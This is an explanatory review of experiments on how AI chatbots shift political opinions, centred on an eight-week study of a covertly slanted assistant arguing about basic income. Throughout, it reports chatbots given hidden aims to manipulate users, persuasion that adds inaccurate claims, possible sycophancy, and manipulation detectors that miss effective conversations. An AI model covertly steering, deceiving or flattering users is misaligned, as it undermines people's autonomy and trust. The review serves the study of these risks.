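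In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can mislead. They gave 20 agents opinions that averaged 0.50 on an invented policy question, stored each opinion as a number outside the language model, and set how stubborn each agent would be. With almost no stubbornness, the agents reached a consensus, but where it settled depended on the language model: 0.50 for GPT-5.4, 0.44 for its smaller version, 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 for Llama 4 Scout. Claude and Llama tended to misstate or misread opinions in one direction, and the error grew as agents repeated what they had heard. When some agents were stubborn, disagreement persisted and the final opinions closely matched the predictions of the Friedkin–Johnsen equations.

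These results illustrate how a small shared slant can take over a population that has no anchor. But Akbar and colleagues chose how stubborn the simulated people were, and they state that their simulations do not predict how human opinion will change. The larger set of simulations also had no human data for comparison. Adding agents or rounds would not help, because only experiments on people can measure how much weight they give to their prior views, to a chatbot and to each other. Simulations are more useful for planning those experiments. A researcher can build in a known amount of spillover, run the proposed design hundreds of times, and see how often it detects the effect before paying any participants.

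## What a single session with an AI changes

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side typically shifts people's opinions by about a third of a standard deviation, measured immediately afterwards. Most of the shift disappears within a month, though a small part can last for most of a year. Researchers know much less about ordinary sessions, where someone wants information or writing help and nobody is arguing a case.

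### Chatbots told to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political statements. The model argued for one side, in conversations that averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. People rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, agreement ended up 9.4 points higher than among people who had no persuasive conversation.

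These are points on a rating scale, not changes in the share of people who hold a view, although the researchers call them percentage points. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, the SD would be 29 points and the shift about 0.33 SD, close to the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues measured for one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more than the message did. Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models, their training and their instructions.

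| Change | Added shift in agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
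| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size and differ in their post-training. A routine update can therefore change a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale. Tailoring messages to individuals made little difference, despite years of worry about microtargeting. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

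Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in people's views. But the claims also became less reliable. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot combining every effective technique would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

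The instruction to use facts does not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that it slightly helped Claude and Grok but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 to 13 percentage points. (They did measure the share of people who supported a policy.)

They also compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation and by 13.5 after a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had found that chatbots were no more persuasive than such videos, so newer models appear to have improved. The comparison favors the chatbots, though, because the conversations took longer. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, which takes two or three minutes just to read, so the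 video might still be more persuasive per minute of attention.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. According to Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), US participants whose chatbot argued for the candidate they opposed moved roughly 2 to 4 points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale.

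Lin and colleagues measured effects on voting intentions by comparing people who heard an AI make the case for one candidate with people who heard the case for the other, so the difference between the groups combines two effects in opposite directions. In the United States, that difference was 3.1 percentage points in intended votes for Kamala Harris and 2.2 in intended votes for Donald Trump. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives the effect of persuasion in one direction, which was 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada and Poland, the differences between groups were between 6 and 10 points.

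Shifts were much larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, reaching double digits on the 100-point scale, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Kalla and Broockman found the same contrast in human campaigning, which moved votes on ballot measures but hardly at all in general elections.

Chatbots also had a larger effect here when they could use facts. In Canada, the group difference in votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was 9.8 points when the chatbot could use facts and about 3 when it was told to avoid them. Across the three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

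### AI against expert persuaders

A 9-point shift is easier to interpret if we know what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited people with both the skill and the incentive to persuade. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations.

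| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 points |

None of the individual human persuaders did reliably better than the AI. But its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's length and speed. Without these limits, it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage seems to come mainly from delivering more information in the time available.

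*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. A chatbot, paid human persuaders and a static text all used the same list of arguments for a middle position on immigration, and Walter found no significant difference between their effects. With around 280 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot.

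Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. People who talked with the AI gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

### Slanted help with writing

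A writing assistant's suggestions can change users' views even though the users aren't debating anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant the researchers had set to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

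*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments on slanted autocomplete, with 2,582 people. Attitudes moved about half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* (Particle.news). If answers were spread evenly over the scale, that would be about 0.35 SD, as much as a whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot. This seems surprisingly large. One possible reason is that people read the suggestions while composing an argument, then gave their opinion on the same subject soon afterwards.

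Writing help doesn't change people's views just because it comes from an AI. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people in divisive online conversations an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved, but participants' policy positions did not measurably change.

A model can also slant personal advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o about everyday matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, for instance to make the user more dependent on it or more willing to spend. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. A company that searched its logs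 for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that changed people's minds most.

### Information and discussion

Many of the political questions people ask chatbots are requests for information. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions about three California ballot measures from the state's official voter guide. In October 2024, they gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or the guide itself. Chatbot users got 89% of the harder quiz questions right, compared with 76% for guide users. A week later, with neither tool available, the two groups scored the same.

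The chatbot had no clear effect on how people voted. But only 913 people completed the last survey, so the standard error on the share voting yes would be about 3 percentage points before any adjustment. The experiment could easily miss an effect of 5 points. Both groups also had the same information available, so the result doesn't show what happens when a chatbot selects its facts differently from other sources.

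The experiment in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is closer to an ordinary political conversation. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans either to discuss policy proposals with one of six popular models or to talk about travel instead. The models had no instructions to take a side. The researchers chose 65 proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers measure opinions before and after.

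About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On proposals about American politics, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That figure counts movement in either direction and includes the random variation that appears whenever people answer a question twice, so it could be this large even if the average opinion had not changed.

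The average did change on some proposals, and it tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. Such movement is not necessarily evidence of a common slant, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same accurate facts will also move many people the same way. A forecaster who counted all of it as bias would overstate the problem. But a chatbot could still be slanted on any one of the 65 proposals, even if the changes across all of them correlate with the polls.

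### Whether models lean the same way

Rival chatbots may not offset each other's effects on belief. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between their six models on any topic, after allowing for the number of comparisons. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD between two models on one topic, even with precise measurement of people's earlier views.

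There is other evidence that the models have similar leanings. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the political biases in different models' writing were highly correlated. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, cite research that found a left-wing slant in what models write about American politics. If these findings are right, switching from one chatbot to another would do little to offset the slant, and net direction on such topics could be well above zero. But nobody can infer the size of the effect on readers from the size of the slant in a model's writing.

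### Flattery

A chatbot may also agree with whoever is using it, and Hewitt and colleagues found a possible sign of this. In the deliberative polls, people's views on American politics moved closer together, and the standard deviation of their answers fell by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. After conversations with the models, the standard deviation rose by 0.11. The researchers suggest that models tell users what they want to hear, whereas other citizens disagree with them. They did not test that explanation, and the rise was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07).

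Flattery shifts the average opinion unless people are evenly split. Suppose 70% of people support a policy, and a chatbot moves everyone 0.01 SD further towards the side they already favour. The average then moves by 0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.004 SD, towards the majority. Almost nobody changes sides, so a yes/no poll would show little difference.

A single conversation with a chatbot could affect an election through turnout. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, talking to a chatbot that backed their own candidate raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100. The effect was similar for Harris and Trump supporters, so the two effects would roughly cancel out if both groups used such chatbots equally. There was no significant effect in Canada.

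### Warnings about bias

People discount a source they think is working for the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT try to correct it. Some participants first read that the model's training data favoured sources close to the opposing party. One version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

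Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warning probably reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%, because part of the 1.20-point drop was not persuasion, and the warning could not have reduced that part. The researchers had picked people who had just endorsed a misconception, and some of them would have endorsed it less strongly the second time even without a conversation.

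In the experiments with slanted autocomplete, people's attitudes shifted despite warnings. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The warnings may have failed because of how they were worded. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect significantly more than telling them it had some unspecified bias. People given the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more. A general disclaimer under the text box probably does little to encourage either.

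### How much lasts

Several of these studies contacted participants again. The table gives the effect straight afterwards and what remained.

| Study and session | Straight afterwards | At follow-up | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash and colleagues: harder quiz questions after using BallotBot | 14 points more correct | No difference in quiz scores after a week | None detected |
| Walter: chatbot arguing for a middle position on Ukraine | Polarisation about 20 points lower | Still significant after 29 days | Some |
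| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): GPT-4o on political issues | About 9 points | Still significant after a month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues: chatbot on college tuition | 13 points | 5 points after a month | About 40% |
| Lin and colleagues: chatbot on US presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | Not distinguishable from zero after more than a month | About 26% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): AI on political issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | About 15% |
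| The same study: human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | About 5% |

Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect lasted, which is higher than the figure in the table, and Vargiu and Nai repeat this estimate. It is based on a correlation among people with the same starting answer. Those who moved further during the conversation also tended to be further from that answer a month later. The slope was 0.34, which Lin and colleagues interpret as 34% of the effect lasting.

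But noise in survey answers can produce such a slope even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. If two people both answer 50 before the conversation, and afterwards one answers 50 and the other 60, the one who answered 60 probably held a slightly higher opinion all along and will tend to answer higher next month too. If opinions never change, and 80% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people while 20% is fresh noise each time, the expected slope is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2), or 0.44. Lin and colleagues support their method with simulations, but these leave out noise in the first answer. Directly comparing the randomly assigned groups is safer, but too imprecise to show whether any of the effect on candidate preference lasted.

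The ten-month result is the most informative for a forecast. With 40% monthly retention, the adstock formula predicts that about 0.01% of an effect would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% remained, which they could measure only because the original effect was so large. Together with the one-month results, this suggests that a conversation's effect falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. Going from 40% after one month to 15% after ten implies a loss of about 11% a month, or a half-life of around six months.

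That half-life is a rough estimate, because the follow-ups come from different experiments with different models. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-month effect is also wide, at 0.4 to 3.3 points, which is consistent with a half-life of anywhere from about two months to more than a year. Even so, the 1.9 points that remained after ten months is about 0.07 SD, which is noticeable for one conversation. By comparison, the effect of Rick Perry's television ads in Texas had almost vanished within a week.

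Effects that last for months are hard to explain as participants reporting new opinions just to please the researchers. Walter made that explanation even less likely by running the follow-up under another name and with a different design, to make it look like an unrelated survey. Effects on behaviour may fade faster than effects on attitudes. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could detect neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers'.

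### Recruited people and assigned topics

In all these experiments, researchers recruited people, usually for pay, and assigned them to a session. In many, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes of the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Someone who doesn't know that an AI is slanted has less reason to resist it, but may also pay less attention.

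The median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Hardly anyone took up Chen and colleagues' offer of a paid conversation on Meta's platforms. Participants in the BallotBot experiment could keep using the chatbot for free in the weeks before an election they could vote in, but only about 14% opened it again before the next survey.

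People who raise a political question themselves may respond differently from people who are paid to discuss one. They may be more open because they want an answer, or they may already have a view and be looking for support. The choice of issues in the 2026 experiments also probably made the AI's effect larger than it would be on a typical topic, because the debaters picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively and the AI then argued the same positions.

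These results therefore measure what happens once a conversation about a particular issue is under way, not how often such conversations occur.

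## Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

A company that runs a popular chatbot can instruct it to bring up an issue that users haven't raised. That seems to be why Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025. Newsday (2025) reported that when the computer scientist Jen Golbeck showed Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it answered with a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, said that an employee had, without permission, changed Grok's instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

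If this was an attempt at persuasion, it was clumsy. The replies made nearly identical points whatever the question, users shared them widely, and the replies stopped by the next day. Some did not endorse the claim. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, quote one reply stating that courts dismiss "white genocide" as a myth. A slant that users did not notice could last much longer. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to measure how much such a slant would change people's opinions.

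### The assistant and the three groups

The assistant worked much like a commercial one, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user chose the advanced option. In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled, and 3,160 of them were active enough to take part in the main experiment. These volunteers voted more often than other registered voters and were more likely to be Democrats (about 51%, compared with 39% of all registered voters in those states).

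For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks such as planning trips. They could also import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had an assistant with a covert instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
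- 1,106 people, the control group, kept the unmodified assistant.
- 632 people also kept the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The covert instruction told the assistant to make its case only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and to keep it short.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which appeals to equality or family tradition changed attitudes across party lines. AI companies may also have a reason to promote the policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to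 job losses from AI.

### How rarely the topic came up

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, making the same changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

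| Conversations over eight weeks | Average per person in the covert group |
| --- | --- |
| All conversations | 65 |
| Basic income mentioned | 2.2 |
| Assistant argued its assigned side | 1.2 |

So the "eight weeks of stealth persuasion" in the paper's title came to little more than one persuasive conversation per person.

It is hard to tell how many openings the assistant passed up. One classifier found that people wrote something that could have led to basic income in about 18 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned it in 11% of those. But that classifier counted openings loosely. Economic problems, everyday money and work came up in at most 6% of conversations, or about four per person, and if only those count, the assistant used about half its openings. A less restrained assistant could therefore have raised basic income roughly two to nine times as often without changing what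 people talked about.

On other political issues, there would have been fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

The assistant also argued for a basic income more readily than against it. People assigned to hear arguments in favour had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for people assigned to hear arguments against. When arguing against the policy, the assistant often began by acknowledging its benefits. The two instructions differed only in which side the assistant was told to argue, so a chatbot might follow instructions to push opinion in one direction more readily for one company than it would follow the opposite instructions for another.

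### The effect on opinions

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income. About 81% of each group responded, so differences in who dropped out are unlikely to have biased the results. Before the openly persuasive conversation, the researchers compared the covert group with the other two groups combined to increase precision.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
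| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, everyone assigned | 0.034 SD | about 0 to 0.069 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, people exposed because of it | 0.068 SD | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.305 to 0.412 |

An effect of 0.034 SD is about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant, based on a one-sided test they specified in advance (p = 0.025). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

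The second row of the table shows the effect on the exposed. This is the unrounded value of the 0.034 SD figure divided by 0.51, because the covert instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points.

This calculation counts people as unexposed if the assistant mentioned basic income to them but never clearly argued its side. If those weaker mentions also changed opinions, the same total shift was spread over more people. Dividing by 0.60 instead of 0.51 would give about 0.057 SD.

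The researchers also asked one of the three questions every week. The seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero. There was no clear sign that the effect grew over time, but a gradual increase would have been very hard to detect. A steady climb to 0.034 SD over eight weeks would add only about 0.004 SD a week, and each weekly estimate had a standard error of 0.017 to 0.020. Exposure was also concentrated near the end, after the researchers changed the platform.

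### Why the effect was small

Both models were persuasive in a test before launch. The researchers had 1,000 people recruited online discuss either basic income or an unrelated topic with one of the two models. A single persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The slant being hidden was not the problem either, because a covert slant can change opinions when people spend time on the topic. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the assistant had hidden instructions about social media and mental health. It argued to half the participants that social media is beneficial and gave the other half a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, and those who heard the one-sided version ended up 0.17 SD more favourable to social media.

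Rare openings only partly explain the small effect on basic income. The people who did encounter an argument moved by only 0.068 SD. If rarity were the only reason, they should have moved by about 0.36 SD, the shift seen after an overt conversation.

One likely reason is that the arguments were short. The assistant devoted a median of 54 words to basic income when it raised the policy covertly, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. If persuasion were proportional to word count, the covert version would move people by about 0.09 SD. The real relationship is surely less simple, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and 54 words can't contain much.

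Fading is another. The researchers looked separately at people who had had an opening for basic income shortly before they took the final survey.

| Last opening before the survey | Effect of assignment | Standard error | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same day | 0.122 SD | 0.055 | 289 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 SD | 0.035 | 623 |
| Within seven days | 0.059 SD | 0.021 | 1,834 |
| Everyone | 0.034 SD | 0.018 | 2,566 |

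For the 24-hour group, the effect on the exposed was about 0.14 SD, twice as large as in the full sample. We would expect this pattern if most of the effect disappeared within days, as it did for campaign ads. But the researchers did not randomise when openings occurred, and they warn against treating these estimates as causal. People who had recently discussed money or work may have been easier to persuade on this subject. The estimates for the smaller groups are also imprecise.

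The social media pilot gives better evidence of fading because it followed the same randomly assigned groups over time. The effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth to the eighth week, and was 0.03 after nine weeks. The standard errors were about 0.04 SD, so the effect may not have changed from the fifth week on, and it may have been zero after nine weeks.

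In the pilot, the change in one belief lasted better than the rest. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks, whereas people's overall judgement of whether social media does more good than harm was barely different after three weeks. Perhaps people remembered a fact they thought they had learned but forgot why it had seemed important. The researchers did not plan this comparison, so the difference may also be due to chance.

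These explanations fit together fairly well. A short mention might move someone by about 0.1 SD at first. Fading would reduce that to perhaps 0.07 by the time of the survey. About half the group never saw a clear argument, which brings the average down to 0.034.

Fading also affects the comparison between covert and overt persuasion. Velez and colleagues emphasise that one overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. But they measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. If the overt effect faded to 40% in a month, as in several other experiments, it would be about 0.14 SD, or four times the covert effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

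### More openings, no larger effect

If covert mentions add up, people who encounter more of them should shift their opinions further. To test this, the researchers predicted how often the assistant would raise basic income with each person by replaying, under the covert instruction, that person's conversations from the first four weeks. The third of people with the most predicted mentions went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any further.

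Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the covert messages did little to persuade their recipients. I would put less weight on it, because the experiment was too small to detect the difference they were looking for.

If each persuasive conversation moved people by about 0.03 SD (0.034 / 1.2), the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The standard error on the difference between these two groups is about 0.04 SD, so the result does not show whether the effects add up.

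### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group did notice something, rating the assistant higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them (0.13 points on a five-point scale) and for feeling biased (0.12 points). Differences of this size would arise if about one person in eight answered a point higher and everyone else answered the same. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. All four differences were only just statistically significant.

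These participants may have been more alert than ordinary users, because the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. Despite their suspicion, they trusted the assistant about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. The payments gave them a reason to stay, so the experiment cannot show how many would have stopped using a commercial chatbot.

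Other experiments suggest that most people miss a hidden motive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one. When it tried to persuade them, 61% did, and when it also tried to hide the persuasion, 41% did. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 15% when it also tried to hide this. Concealment therefore reduced detection, but it also removed more than half of the persuasive effect, measured against simply listing sponsored books first.

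People may also be satisfied with advice that works against them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested AI advisers, some of which had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Advisers with only the hidden aim were nearly as effective as those that also used established psychological tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the experiment had 233 participants, and preferences in financial decisions shifted towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 87% of participants called one kind of hidden-aim adviser helpful in those decisions, and 79% said the same of the other.

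Choosing a book or a fitness tracker is different from changing a political opinion. In both experiments, the purpose of the conversation was to make that choice, so the chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to persuade.

More forceful political persuasion would be easier to notice. When participants rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, they scored the overt conversation about basic income 1.55 SD higher than a conversation on a neutral topic. More forceful persuasion might also make a chatbot less pleasant to use. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led to a covert mention of basic income, generated new replies under the overt instruction, and scored both sets of replies with a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher.

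Outsiders might catch a covert slant even if users do not, because the slant has to appear in the chatbot's replies. Auditors could send a chatbot the same questions regularly and look for changes. They would need to ask about the right topics, though, since the covert assistant mentioned basic income in only about one conversation in 30. After the Grok incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions. Doing so would expose a slant added there but not one added during training.

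### Longer use and growing trust

People might become easier to persuade as they get used to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

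With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot from one day to the next and rated it as more competent and useful. They also became more willing to follow its advice, by about 0.08 SD per session. Personalisation made little difference to most of these changes. On the first day, however, people given either personalised version were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less receptive to advice than people given the non-personalised one. The version with a memory had no stored information yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

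These results fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring arguments to individuals adds little persuasion. They are weaker evidence that repeated use itself makes people more receptive. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without one, and the topic changed each day. Akbulut and colleagues also analysed only participants who finished all five sessions, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to quit.

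Greater trust does not necessarily lead to more political persuasion either. In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion moved people who trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 SD and people who did not by 0.021 SD, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who has relied on the same chatbot for years may respond differently from someone who has used one for three months, and neither study can show by how much.

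### Limits in both directions

Some features of the eight-week experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to have conversations, encouraged them to discuss economics, and chose an issue on which opinions are easy to move. The same instruction would probably shift opinions less on a prominent partisan issue.

Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not bias the sources the assistant found in web searches. They also did not train the models to be more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues found can add to their effect. A company could slant answers on many issues at once, which would give it far more chances to persuade people but also give auditors more chances to notice.

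The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief, occasional, hidden argument on one issue has little effect within two months. Velez and colleagues go further and conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. Their results do not establish that, because they tested only one covert instruction, and many other approaches fall between a 54-word aside and an open attempt to change someone's mind.

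Even for this instruction, the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. On a yes/no version of the question about a $1,500 monthly basic income, the estimated shift was 1 percentage point, but the confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7, and a shift of 3.7 points would decide many referendums.

The results also don't show what would happen after the eight weeks. The effect may already have levelled off at around 0.034 SD, or it may grow by that amount every eight weeks and reach about 0.22 SD after a year. Growth that fast is unlikely because effects faded in the social media pilot, but a small part of each effect could last and add up. The data fit this slower growth just as well as they fit no growth.

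## Chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections

Velez and colleagues' assistant had few chances to mention a basic income because people seldom talked about related topics. During an election, many people bring up politics without prompting. The US midterms of 3 November 2026 may have been the first in which large numbers of voters consulted chatbots, and the midterms provide better data on exposure than paid experiments can. Some commentators have also looked for the effects of AI persuasion in the results, but those effects are much harder to detect than exposure.

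### How often people asked about politics

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in the run-up to the election. According to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. These included people following the news, doing research for a university course and dealing with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

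On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Political conversations unrelated to the election stayed at roughly 5% of the total, so nearly all the increase came from the election. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. In judicial races and on ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide.

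The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave an AI an hour-long video of a school board campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely than he did agreed with his choices. But Rand warned that AI tends to reflect users' own biases back at them. Voters in a school board race may have little other information to rely on.

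Primaries offer a good test of whether the election caused the extra political questions, because states hold them in different months. Free Systems, which studies AI and democracy, made this comparison in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, using data Anthropic had released on conversations in April and May 2026. In eight states with May primaries, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Free Systems estimates that a primary raised the share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

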